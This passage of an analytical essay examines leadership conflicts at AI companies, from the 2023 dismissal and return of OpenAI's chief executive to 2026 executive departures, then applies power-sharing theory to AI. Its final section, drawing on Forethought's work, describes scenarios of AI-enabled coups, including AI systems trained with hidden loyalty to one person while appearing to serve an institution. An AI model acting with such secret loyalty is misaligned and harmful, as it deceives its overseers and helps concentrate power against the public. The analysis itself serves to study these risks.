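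Sutskever included this episode in his memo without speaking to Kwon. By 2025 he could not say whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He said he had thought he knew at the time, but was relying on second-hand accounts, and had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". At the trial Musk's lawyer still maintained that Altman had released the model without a safety review.

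Relying on insiders also made it hard for the directors to judge how much evidence they had. Toner said that concerns from both Murati and Sutskever had materially advanced the board's own. Much of Sutskever's evidence came from Murati, so the directors were partly hearing the same evidence twice, but they may have taken it as independent confirmation from two senior executives.

Poor monitoring can explain why the directors distrusted Altman, but not why they acted in November 2023, since they had already known about ChatGPT for a year. By then they also had evidence from inside the management team, and departures from the board had given Altman's critics a majority.

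### Why Murati and Sutskever changed sides

The directors made sure of one another's votes without making sure that employees would support them. Sutskever said he hadn't expected the staff to cheer, or to "feel strongly either way". He had worked with them for years but badly misjudged them, perhaps because secrecy had kept him from asking them. Brezhnev and his allies also needed secrecy in 1964, but they spent a long time winning over the Central Committee before they confronted Khrushchev.

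The directors also said too little once secrecy no longer mattered. Naunihal Singh argues that successful coup plotters persuade everyone that the outcome is settled. OpenAI's directors published a vague statement that set off widespread speculation, and they didn't tell the staff that two of Altman's most senior colleagues had complained about him. Most employees had to choose between a leader they knew and four directors who wouldn't explain themselves.

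According to Toner, Murati's own complaints had been a significant factor in the dismissal, but she showed no interest in telling her team so. Toner said Murati would serve as interim chief executive only if the board could "legitimize" its decision, and didn't see that her own support would do that. "She was waiting to see which way the wind would blow," Toner said, "and she didn't realize that she was the wind." Toner also called her "remarkably passive".

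Toner is describing a coordination problem. If the directors needed Murati's backing to win over the staff, and Murati wanted to see how the staff reacted before she gave it, each was waiting for the other. A clear statement from her on the first day might have persuaded some of her colleagues to accept the decision.

Murati says she never wanted Altman removed. She had complained about how he managed people, but she testified that she wanted him to stay as chief executive and pressed the directors for a fuller justification. "OpenAI was at catastrophic risk of falling apart," she said, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). In June 2026 she told a Bloomberg conference that OpenAI would probably have broken up if she hadn't moved quickly to bring him back.

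Her texts support her on this point. In the early hours of Monday she told Altman she thought he was losing, but she kept helping him. She also told him that the staff letter "wouldn't matter" to the directors. Someone who only wanted to end up on the winning side would have been more careful. But she already knew by then that Microsoft and many employees supported Altman, and the texts don't show what she would have done if the staff had accepted his dismissal.

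Sutskever's reversal is easier to explain. He testified that he signed the letter to try to save the company from destruction (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). In his deposition he denied having worried about losing his shares. He had changed his estimate of what everyone else would do, but not his opinion of Altman, since he stood by the memo's accusations in 2026. He still thought a successful dismissal was justified, but he preferred keeping Altman to a dismissal that made the staff leave.

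The letter made it easier for other employees to reach the same conclusion, because they could see that more and more of their colleagues were willing to leave. Microsoft's offer also meant that those who signed would lose little if the letter failed. If the directors held firm, an OpenAI engineer who had signed could expect a job at Microsoft under Altman. If she stayed while nearly everyone else left, she might have had little to work on.

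It is harder to know how many employees would have left. Signing a letter is much easier than changing employers, and few people would want their names missing from a list that Altman might read on his return. Some probably signed because they expected the threat to succeed, so they would never have to carry it out.

### A majority without an army

The four directors had 67% of the votes on a six-member board, slightly more than the 64% that Khrushchev's opponents had on the Presidium in 1957. Neither majority controlled the people who would have to carry out its decision. Khrushchev's opponents lacked the support of the army and the KGB. The OpenAI directors could appoint Mira Murati, and then Emmett Shear, as chief executive, but they could not make anyone work for them.

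The directors never lost their formal power to remove the CEO. Four of them remained after Altman and Brockman were taken off the board. When Sutskever changed sides, the other three still had a majority, and no employee or investor could vote them out. If they had held firm and everyone who signed the letter had left, they would have lawfully controlled a company with perhaps 70 employees, and possibly fewer than 20.

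Whether that counted as defeat depended on what the directors wanted. Staff who threaten to leave can pressure a board only if its directors want to keep the company running. Murati told Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits" as long as he didn't control artificial general intelligence, the human-level AI that OpenAI was trying to build. Toner's remark about the mission suggests the same. But Sutskever did care, and according to Altman's texts, D'Angelo spent part of the weekend looking for an arrangement the other directors would accept.

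Altman also had the advantage in money and computing power. Microsoft invested $13 billion in OpenAI over several years and supplied the computing capacity OpenAI needed to build its models. Zilis recalled Nadella saying Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". She found this terrifying because OpenAI's founders had worked to avoid that kind of control.

Nadella denied demanding Altman's return. He said Microsoft had asked the board for clarity and had planned to hire OpenAI's staff if necessary. Marc Toberoff, one of Musk's lawyers, said the evidence showed that Nadella was instrumental in reinstating Altman and choosing the new directors. Either way, the hiring plan weakened the board, because employees who were threatening to resign could expect jobs at Microsoft.

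The directors' merger talks with Anthropic can be seen as an attempt to find allies. Anthropic had researchers, investors, and leaders who knew OpenAI well. If the talks had succeeded, the directors would have had an alternative to Altman that didn't depend on his colleagues' consent. But they began looking for allies only after dismissing him, when they had days to arrange a deal that would normally take months.

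This one case can't show whether the staff, the money or the computing power mattered most, because Microsoft's offer combined all three. The board might have won with the same votes and the same poor explanation if Altman had been less popular, or if Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had stayed neutral.

### Was the dismissal a coup?

The dismissal resembled a palace coup in that a close colleague of the leader built a majority in secret, acted without warning and planned to leave the rest of the organisation in place. The most important difference is that the directors were Altman's lawful superiors. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified as a paid expert for Musk, said that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is one of a nonprofit board's main responsibilities, and that it is appropriate for directors to dismiss a chief executive who they conclude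 isn't advancing the mission.

Powell and Thyne count only illegal attempts as coups, and nobody has shown that Altman's removal broke any law. The two men the board had just removed reportedly called it an evil coup. That description was useful to them because it let employees see themselves as defending the company against a seizure of power rather than defying its board.

Some people see Altman's return as the real overthrow. In their view, the board was the legitimate authority, and the chief executive it had dismissed came back with the help of his staff and OpenAI's main investor, and made the directors' departure a condition of his return. Zilis came close to this view when she testified that she was concerned about directors being "expelled" for voting to remove him. The nearest political equivalent would be an autocoup, in which a leader removes the people who can limit his power.

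That comparison has problems too. Altman's supporters also acted within the law, since employees were free to resign and Microsoft was free to hire them. Altman gained no new formal powers, and the new directors had the same right to dismiss him as the old ones had.

The political models fit the second half of the week better if the roles are reversed, so that the board is the ruler, Altman is the challenger, and the employees are the allies who have to choose between them. Altman offered the employees the same work, the same colleagues and a secure employer, and nearly all of them sided with him.

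### Who left the board and the company

| Director in November 2023 | Part in the dismissal | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Dismissed and removed from the board | Returned as chief executive and later rejoined the board |
| Greg Brockman | Removed from the board | Returned as president |
| Ilya Sutskever | Signed the dismissal, then the staff letter | Lost his board seat and left OpenAI in 2024 |
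| Adam D'Angelo | Signed the dismissal | Kept his board seat |
| Helen Toner | Signed the dismissal | Left the board |
| Tasha McCauley | Signed the dismissal | Left the board |

The new board included Bret Taylor, now its chair, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried the new members lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. She also testified that OpenAI closed two teams, one that worked on keeping advanced AI under human control and her own, which worked on preparing for its risks. OpenAI let their members look for other jobs inside the company, but she chose to leave. The closures came months after the new board took over, and her testimony doesn't establish that different directors would have kept the teams.

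Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the dismissal, and its lawyers interviewed Sutskever. He said he had no reason to doubt the two directors' independence but was too far removed from the investigation to judge it. Zilis testified that her biggest concern about the whole episode was that the firm hadn't told the public what had really happened.

Altman's position now looks more secure than it was in 2023. At the trial, Musk's lawyer asked whether Altman, who also sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, could fire himself if he misbehaved. Altman at first avoided a direct answer, then said he had "no present intent" to do so.

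Sutskever resigned in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence. He said he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better. Murati stayed until September 2024 and then started Thinking Machines Lab. Vice-president of research Barret Zoph and the chief research officer announced their departures at the same time (Hetzner, 2024, *Sam Altman says it’s relentless and all-consuming to run OpenAI teams*). Murati testified that the problems she had complained about continued after Altman's return, and that he still put off difficult decisions and told people what they wanted to hear.

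Autocrats who survive a plot often purge the people behind it. Murati and Sutskever, the two executives who had supplied the evidence against Altman, had both left OpenAI by the end of 2024, but nothing in their testimony indicates that he forced either of them out. Murati kept her post for ten months after Altman's return, and both had good reasons to leave, since investors were eager to fund new AI companies run by well-known researchers. Sutskever also kept his OpenAI shares, which by his own estimate gained about $2 billion in value between November 2025 and the trial.

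## When cofounders leave, are sidelined or are forced to back down

Sutskever and Murati each left OpenAI and raised money for their own companies, while Altman stayed in charge. Most known power struggles at AI companies have left the chief executive in place, but they have ended differently for the people on the other side. Some leave by choice (exit), some stay but lose responsibilities (sidelining), and some are dismissed by a superior (removal). Occasionally the more powerful side gives something up under pressure (forced concession). One dispute can include several of these outcomes. An executive who loses half her responsibilities in April may resign in August, and the company may call both changes a reorganisation.

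### Musk's bid for control of OpenAI

By 2017 OpenAI's founders could see that they needed far more money than donations would bring in, and they discussed adding a for-profit company. At the start of the 2026 trial, OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, said Elon Musk, the largest early donor, had wanted to own more than half of the for-profit company, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026). Savitt said Musk also tried to merge OpenAI with Tesla, and stopped his quarterly donations of $5 million in the middle of the talks. Musk testified that he had accepted the idea of a for-profit arm, with a limit on its profits, as long as the tail didn't "wag the dog".

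Emails released in the litigation help to explain why his cofounders refused. Musk had told them that he would control the company at first but that this would change quickly. In September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman replied that his terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control" over artificial general intelligence. They wrote that he had said he didn't want that, but had negotiated as though control mattered to him a great deal. This was a commitment problem, because once Musk owned a majority, his cofounders would have had no way to make him give it up.

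Musk left the board in February 2018. OpenAI said he was leaving to avoid a conflict of interest with Tesla's AI work, and its announcement did not mention the fight over control. His main leverage had been money, which others could also supply. OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, and Microsoft began investing the same year.

### The founders of Anthropic

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with six former colleagues. He seems to have tried to change OpenAI first. In the 2023 memo about Altman, Sutskever, relying on what Murati had told him, wrote that Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, and faulted Altman for not taking a firm position on either demand.

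Amodei described the decision differently in a 2024 podcast interview, saying that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive and that it is better to take people you trust and pursue your own. The two accounts are compatible, since a person may reach that view after losing the argument.

Altman and Brockman kept their jobs, and several of the people most worried about safety left OpenAI. But the departures also created a competitor, Anthropic. By August 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year and OpenAI's at just over $40 billion, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, an industry newsletter. OpenAI's staff could now work for another leading developer, where they already knew some of the managers.

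### The departures from xAI

Musk founded xAI in 2023 with 11 others. By mid-February 2026, half of the 12 founders had left, and by the end of March all of Musk's cofounders reportedly had.

They gave various reasons for leaving. Kyle Kosic went back to OpenAI, Igor Babuschkin wanted to start an investment firm with an interest in AI safety, and Greg Yang said he had Lyme disease. Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba announced within about a day of each other in February 2026 that they were leaving, shortly after SpaceX absorbed the company, and both publicly thanked Musk or their colleagues. Musk then said that a reorganisation had required parting ways with some people, so a few of the cofounders may have been forced out. Their friendly farewells don't rule this out, because a cofounder who owns shares in the company and may want to work with Musk again has good reasons to be polite.

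All of Musk's cofounders left xAI, but this did not weaken his power over the company because he controlled the votes. In March he wrote that xAI had not been built right the first time and that he was rebuilding it. He may have been describing the damage done by the departures, or his reason for wanting some of the founders gone.

### A disputed removal at Thinking Machines Lab

The next dispute was at Murati's company, Thinking Machines Lab, where she was chief executive. Barret Zoph, who had left OpenAI when she did, was a cofounder and the chief technology officer. On 14 January 2026 Murati announced that the company had parted ways with him. About an hour later Fidji Simo, who then ran OpenAI's products and business, announced that Zoph was returning to OpenAI with two colleagues, including another cofounder, Luke Metz.

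Simo told her staff that Zoph had told Murati on the Monday that he was thinking of leaving, and that Murati had fired him on the Wednesday. Thinking Machines reportedly had concerns about his conduct, which Simo said she did not share. By Simo's account, then, Zoph might soon have left anyway. An autocrat who purges an ally can usually keep him from joining a rival, but Zoph's move to a rival became public about an hour after his dismissal did, and two of his colleagues went with him.

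### OpenAI's senior executives in 2026

At least 11 senior executives and project leaders left OpenAI between April and mid-July 2026, and two others changed roles, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026), a Chinese report. More followed in August. The stated and reported causes differed widely, although so many changes in five months can look like a purge.

| Executive | What happened | Cause given or reported |
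|---|---|---|
| Fidji Simo, head of products and business | Took medical leave in April, became a part-time adviser in July | Health |
| Kate Rouch, chief marketing officer | Left after an announcement in April | Health |
| Bill Peebles, head of the Sora video project | Left in April | Strategy: OpenAI cut the project |
| Kevin Weil, head of OpenAI for Science | Left in April | Strategy: OpenAI merged his team into another |
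| Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer | Moved to "special projects" in April, announced his exit in August | New venture |
| Chris Malone, head of data centres | Left in August | Reorganisation |
| Denise Dresser, chief revenue officer | Left in August | Removal |
| Sarah Friar, chief financial officer | Stayed | Reported disagreement with Altman |

Nothing in these reports suggests that anyone forced Simo out. Health is a common pretext for removing rulers, as it was with Bourguiba and Khrushchev, and Simo would have been a plausible target because some employees thought power had been moving from Altman to her. But *Фіджі Сімо залишає посаду №2 в OpenAI* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch story, reports that she disclosed her illness herself in April and wrote to the staff in July that her leave had proved longer and harder than expected. In May the company still expected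 her back and said she had worked with Brockman on its latest reorganisation, according to the *Wired* report quoted in Daring Fireball's *Greg Brockman Officially Takes Control of Products at OpenAI* (2026).

The exits over strategy did involve a conflict. Simo had been closing what managers called "side quests" to concentrate on products that earned money. Peebles wrote in his farewell that a research lab can thrive in the long run only if it keeps exploring in many directions. He lost the argument about priorities, and by leaving he avoided having to work under the new ones.

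The best-documented case of possible sidelining is that of Friar, OpenAI's finance chief. Altman wanted to list the company's shares in 2026, but Friar had told colleagues it wasn't ready, and she worried about his plan to spend $600 billion over five years. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng), drawing on The Information's reporting, said Altman had left her out of some discussions of the company's finances, including one with a major investor about server spending. Since August 2025 she had also reported to Simo instead of Altman, which is unusual for a finance chief.

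However, Friar took over part of Simo's work when Simo went on leave, and OpenAI has since been preparing to list in 2027, which is closer to Friar's timetable than to Altman's. Being left out of meetings evidently didn't end Friar's influence, though the delay may have had nothing to do with her advice.

Malone lost more of his job. TechRadar's *OpenAI data center chief leaves the company as exec exodus continues* reports that managers had split his responsibilities among three executives before he left. He had once reported directly to Brockman, but the reorganisation put infrastructure under a vice-president, Sachin Katti. The change made staying less attractive even without a dismissal.

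Only Dresser's departure is clearly a removal. The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity* reports that Brockman phoned her in August, eight months into her job, to tell her that her time at OpenAI was coming to an end. She was one of several executives Simo had recruited. Losing Simo as a patron may have made her easier to remove, but companies also replace sales chiefs for ordinary commercial reasons.

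Brockman gained the most from these changes. He had lost most of his management duties in 2019, when Altman became chief executive, and had taken a break from the company in 2024 (Сизов, *Керівники OpenAI звільняються з компанії*, 2026). Brockman took over products when Simo went on leave, and later most of the commercial business. By late August, one of his managers was joking that everybody ends up reporting to Greg, and Brockman himself answered only to Altman.

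A ruler who gives so many important posts to one ally takes the risk that Bourguiba took with Ben Ali. But Brockman resigned within hours of Altman's dismissal in 2023, and the two have shown no public sign of rivalry. Parekh sees the consolidation as ordinary tidying before a stock market listing. A long-planned power grab is also less likely because illness created the first vacancy.

### How staff made Greg Brockman back down

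As Brockman's authority at OpenAI grew, employees pressed him to give up an outside political project. He and his wife, Anna, were among the main donors to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a US campaign group that can raise and spend unlimited amounts if it operates independently of candidates). The group backed candidates friendly to the AI industry and campaigned against some who wanted stricter regulation. It said the couple would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026.

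They paid only the first half. Stan (2026) reports in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* that employees saw the donation as an attempt by OpenAI's leaders to block regulation, and that in May they questioned the company's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, about its relationship with the group. They also warned managers that the affair was hurting OpenAI's reputation and could drive talented people to competitors such as Anthropic, according to leaked Slack messages published by Semafor and summarised by the Emirati newspaper الإمارات اليوم in *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك* (2026).

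On 1 June Jason Kwon, by then OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave employees a preview of a blog post on the subject, according to Lovely's Semafor article, *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (2026). In the post, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), OpenAI described the Brockmans' support as personal and said that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI". It also promised to be transparent if it ever began making political donations of its own.

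This didn't satisfy everyone. Ten days later Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt terrible that the super PAC had become "so much of a distraction for people here", and that he had no plans to donate more "at this time". He made no public announcement, and the news came out only when the *New York Times* reported it on 30 September.

The sequence of events and Brockman's own message, which lists staff distraction as a concern, both support the claim that staff forced him to back down. But they were not the only influence on him. The super PAC had told the *Times* to expect his second payment in the first quarter of 2026, so it was already late before the May meeting. In a May interview, Brockman said he disagreed with some of the group's spending decisions. Voters were also turning against AI and data centres, and *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super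 PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) describes the group as almost poisonous to anyone associated with it. The Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC, credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI. That is probably the fairest reading, although the Alliance has an interest in claiming a victory.

In July some OpenAI employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for the Guardrails Alliance. The pledge was less than 1% of what the Brockmans had already given Leading the Future, and it came after Brockman had told the staff he was stopping, so it can't explain his decision. If employees had leverage over him, it came from OpenAI's need for their work.

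The concession was narrow. Brockman kept his post, and in July he took permanent charge of the ChatGPT business. Leading the Future kept his first $25 million and had another $50 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The employees changed one of Brockman's decisions but gained no lasting say over later ones, and the wording of his message left him free to donate again.

### Does easy exit weaken the check on leaders?

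The economist Albert Hirschman gave the classic account of this problem in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who dislike how an organisation is run can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). One of his examples was Nigeria's state railway, which stayed bad despite competition from lorries. The customers who cared most about good service switched to lorries, so the railway lost its most persistent critics. Hirschman also observed that rulers in Latin America had long encouraged their opponents to go into exile.

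The same could happen at an AI company. Suppose six of its ten senior researchers object to a risky plan. If three of them leave and the chief executive replaces them with people who accept it, only three of the ten will object, although nobody has changed their mind. The people most worried about the plan may also be the first to leave.

Boix and Svolik's model of rebellion doesn't include the option of quitting, but their payoffs can be extended to cover it. Suppose a researcher thinks a revolt against the chief executive has an even chance of success. Staying loyal would bring her 0.8 if the revolt fails and nothing if it succeeds, an average of 0.4. Joining would bring her 1, minus a punishment of 0.1 if the revolt fails, an average of 0.95, so she should join. But if a competitor offers her 1.2, she does better to leave, and the revolt loses a supporter.

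The same offer gives her more power before she leaves, which is the argument for seeing exit as the best check on a leader. To keep her, the chief executive has to give her pay or influence over decisions worth at least 1.2, and he will do so if he would lose more than that by her leaving. An employee with nowhere else to go has to take what he offers. Hirschman also argued that managers listen more carefully to people who might leave.

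Which effect is larger depends on how hard the unhappy people are to replace and whether they threaten to leave together. OpenAI could replace Musk's money, and Brockman could do without one sales chief, but neither Brockman nor Altman could easily replace a large share of the researchers. Employees who act together also avoid the problem in the example above, where the plan's opponents leave a few at a time until no one objects any more.

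Anthropic's history gives some support to both arguments. Its founders' departure from OpenAI in 2020 removed a group of senior critics and probably weakened the opposition there. But their new company later gave OpenAI's remaining employees a credible place to go, and by 2026 this was helping them put pressure on Brockman.

However, a threat to leave serves the aims of whoever makes it. OpenAI's staff used one in 2023 to bring Altman back, and another in 2026 against an executive's political spending. Pay can also weaken the threat, because a chief executive can satisfy many unhappy people with shares without changing the disputed decision. Such threats check leaders best when employees care about the decision itself and could work elsewhere. They do little for members of the public whose interests the employees don't share.

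### Nvidia and the price of losing a founder

Leaders are hard to replace too, and a board knows this when it considers dismissing one. Nvidia, which supplies most leading AI developers with chips, is an example. Its cofounder Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November 2026 after reports about his personal relationships, one of which raised national security questions. This was not a quarrel between a leader and his allies over a broken bargain, although *Nvidia reverses course, reinstating Jensen Huang as CEO* (Dotson, 2026) mentions reports that the directors were already discussing his replacement.

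Nvidia's board ruled out Huang's return five days after he resigned, according to *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 23 November the board voted unanimously to reinstate him. Huang owns only a few per cent of Nvidia, so he could not have outvoted the other shareholders to get his job back.

Investors' reactions suggest one reason for the reversal. The shares fell by almost 33% after the scandal broke and rose by around 29% on Huang's reinstatement. The fall also reflected fears about investigations and export controls, so it overstates how much investors thought he was worth. The rise is a better guide but still imperfect, because the board announced at the same time that information from senior US officials had left it confident his return posed no national security risk. Even a small part of that rise would be worth far more than the $200 million cost of firing an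 ordinary chief executive in Taylor's model.

The directors took Huang back with new checks on him. NVIDIA announced that independent directors would continue their investigation, that a new committee would oversee national security and export controls, and that it would hire a chief compliance officer. Closer monitoring may be the most a board can get when it can't easily do without a leader. But these directors will find it harder to threaten Huang with dismissal over what they learn, since everyone has seen them take him back.

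### Conflicts that stay private

Researchers can't use these cases to estimate how often each outcome happens, because they can count only the conflicts that become public. A cofounder's exit is hard to hide, but a concession may leave no trace outside a Slack channel. Brockman's stayed out of the news for more than three months. The details of Musk's bid for control emerged years later, and largely because he and OpenAI fell out again.

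Suppose a company has ten disputes. Six end in a concession by its leaders, three in an exit and one in a removal. If the exits and the removal are public but only one concession leaks, outsiders will know of five disputes and conclude that leaders conceded 20% of the time, when the true figure is 60%. Outsiders could also overestimate how often leaders concede, if most employees who object get nowhere and keep quiet about it.

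Companies can make it harder to learn why people left. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and its exit papers allowed it to cancel the shares of people who refused. People who had left over a disagreement had a strong financial reason not to say so. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists reported it.

Lawsuits, leaks and intense press coverage have made OpenAI far easier to study than its competitors. It accounts for most of the conflicts described here, but that doesn't show its leaders quarrel more than those at Google DeepMind or Meta. Leaders at a company that seems peaceful may have resolved their disputes, or they may be better at keeping them private.

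## What changes when AI systems can do the work of a leader's allies

OpenAI's employees had leverage over Greg Brockman in 2026 because the company needed their work. The staff letter that helped bring back Sam Altman in 2023 was effective for the same reason. If AI systems could do that work, the employees' departure would do the company little harm. Generals and officials would likewise lose their leverage over a head of state if AI systems could run the army and the ministries.

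Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025) that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power over a country, including an established democracy. AI systems would do work that once needed many human supporters. Heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI developers are best placed to attempt such a coup.

### How AI could remove the need for consent

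Like Svolik's and Myerson's arguments, this one starts from the fact that even a dictator needs other people. Soldiers, civil servants and workers can refuse orders, and their refusal can matter even if they never join a plot. Ceauşescu fell in 1989 after Romania's army stopped using force against the protesters. Forethought says people's reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders has been a crucial check on power throughout history.

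AI could weaken this check most directly if systems that obey one leader took over people's jobs. A leader has to earn and keep a soldier's loyalty, but developers could build an AI system to obey whoever is in charge. They might do so even if nobody intends a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company trains AI systems to replace its senior engineers and to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want ethical limits as well, but managers argue that these would slow the work down, so the finished systems will carry out orders that are legal but unethical.

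Armies would face a similar difficulty. The head of state is often the lawful commander, so military AI systems should normally obey him, but it is hard to specify in advance when they should stop. In a constitutional crisis, different authorities may disagree about what the law requires. Officials may also deploy the systems during a war before anyone has decided when they should disobey.

An AI system could also appear to serve an institution while secretly serving one person. Forethought thinks a senior executive at a leading developer would be best placed to arrange this, especially once AI systems do most of the development and few people look at the details. In April 2025 it judged that this would be very hard to do unnoticed, because developers could still train only crude deception into models.

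Even if people still staffed the army and the ministries, a few leaders could keep the strongest AI systems to themselves. Groups with equally good advice on strategy and persuasion can check one another, but a leader who alone had such advice could outmanoeuvre everyone else. He could also use it to get AI systems loyal to him adopted elsewhere, so these dangers reinforce one another.

All of this requires AI that outperforms the best human experts at the work that matters for seizing power. Systems that are openly or secretly loyal to a leader are most dangerous once governments or armies use them widely. Nobody has yet carried out a coup of this kind, so the argument rests on reasoning and invented scenarios.

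### What power-sharing theory implies

No study of autocracies covers a ruler who had machines to do his allies' work, so applying power-sharing theory to AI is an inference. The theory does clearly imply that AI that obeys only the ruler would make him less dependent on allies. In Boix and Svolik's formula, the fraction of allies who must defect to bring him down rises with his own share of power, and an automated army or research staff that obeys only him adds to that share. If a government needs 0.6 of all power to survive and the ruler alone holds 0.6, he needs no allies and has no reason to bargain with anyone.

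A ruler with a fully automated state would be safer than an established autocrat in Svolik's sense, because the ruler wouldn't need officials and commanders to obey. Stalin's colleagues couldn't remove him after the purges, but he still needed people to run the ministries and command the troops.

Allies might not notice this change in time to stop it. In Svolik's model, they hesitate over each small power grab because it may have an innocent explanation, and saving money is a very good explanation for automation. If a chief executive replaces a team of safety reviewers with AI systems, the remaining employees can't easily tell whether he did it to cut costs or to avoid objections.

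The people who help a leader automate also face an extreme form of the problem Myerson's captains face. Forethought points out that after an AI-enabled coup, the new ruler could replace even his closest supporters. Captains who foresaw this would refuse to fight for him, so human accomplices should be harder to recruit. But this offers little protection if the leader needs only a few accomplices, or if each sees only one harmless-looking part of the plan.

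Staff at an AI company could lose their leverage gradually or all at once, depending on whether the AI systems can work without them. Suppose nine in ten employees leave, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do. If human work and AI work add together, a company that has automated 80% of its work keeps that 80% and a tenth of the rest, or 82% of its output. But if every product needs both kinds of work, the shortage of people limits all of the company's output.

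| Share of the work that AI systems do | Output left if the two kinds of work add together | Output left if every product needs both |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 55% | 10% |
| 80% | 82% | 10% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the right-hand column, employees keep all their leverage until the last human task disappears. Real companies probably fall somewhere between the two columns.

The few people a leader still can't replace may even gain power, because they maintain the AI systems, control access to them and decide what the systems may do. A leader who replaces thousands of employees with AI systems run by a few people depends on those few as a ruler depends on a palace guard, and so faces a new version of the guardianship dilemma. A plotter in that group would need far fewer accomplices than Ben Ali did in 1987.

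### How much of the work AI does in late 2026

AI systems already do a large share of research at the leading developers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's AI agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing code for running models. It also reports that OpenAI still describes humans as central to AI development.

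At a 46% success rate, an agent would complete five such tasks in a row only about 2% of the time if successes were independent, so people still have to notice and correct many failures.

The nonprofit evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier (AP, 2026). The estimate is uncertain, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR thinks AI's own contribution to the research probably explains most of the increase.

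Doubling the pace of AI research takes much more than twice the labour. Ajeya Cotra explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

1. Models improve through more computing power and through better methods. If only the methods improve faster, they must do so perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
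2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and only labour increases, it has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or about four to nine times.
3. Discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the faster pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times as much as people could supply without AI.

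Cotra calls the last figure very uncertain, though Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times.

If AI made each researcher ten times as productive, employees could become either easier or harder to do without. If nine-tenths of the researchers left, the remaining tenth could still supply as much labour as the whole staff did before AI, but the company would have only a tenth of the labour it had just before they left. In Cotra's simple model, its rate of finding better methods would fall only to about a third, because it would keep its computing power. Competitors could hire the people who left and give them similar AI systems. A chief executive in a close race would care more about that loss than about whether the company still had as much labour as it did before AI.

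So far, AI has made researchers much more productive without making them dispensable. It also hasn't replaced a chief executive's other allies, because research agents can't supply the votes, money and equipment that directors, investors and chip suppliers contribute. Heads of state depend on armies and ministries, and AI's success at research tasks is weak evidence about whether either could run without people.

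However, researchers' position could change quickly. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's internal data, in which AI leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to fully automating it by the end of the year.

### Rivals, armies and models that refuse

A leader gains little from exclusive access if competitors catch up within months. Forethought accepts that the danger is much greater when one developer is far ahead, but expects fewer developers to remain competitive as costs rise and AI speeds up its own development. Governments might also merge the leading projects for national security.

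Faster progress also makes the same delay more serious. If the leading company doubles its pace, being six months behind means as large a gap in capability as being a year behind did before. Companies also use their strongest models internally before releasing them, so outsiders may underestimate the gap.

Competition between AI developers protects the public better than it protects employees. A second strong developer can help expose or resist a takeover by the first. But employees can credibly threaten to leave only if a rival would hire them, and rivals have less reason to do so if their own AI systems do the same work. If automation spreads evenly, researchers could lose their leverage at every company at about the same time.

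States control armies, police and courts, and the head of an AI company who tried to defy the government would still depend on buildings, power supplies and bank accounts that officials can seize. This is a good reason to doubt that a chief executive could take over a country soon. The reason is weaker if the state's own forces run on that company's AI systems, and it doesn't apply to a president or a general, who already commands force. The state's control of the army also doesn't help stop a chief executive from becoming impossible to remove within the company.

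AI systems might also refuse to take part. Developers already train models to turn down harmful requests, and Forethought wants them to train models to obey the law and reject requests to insert hidden loyalties. A well-trained model might check a ruler more reliably than a person would, since the ruler couldn't threaten its family or offer it a government post. Copies of a model would also coordinate more easily than officers do, because they would probably all react the same way.

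If copies of an AI model all react alike to an order, they could all obey it. A ruler who orders an army to fire on a crowd has to worry that any unit might refuse, whereas one flaw in a model's training could lead every copy to obey. The people who control the training can also change what the model refuses to do, and some AI company employees already use versions with few restrictions.

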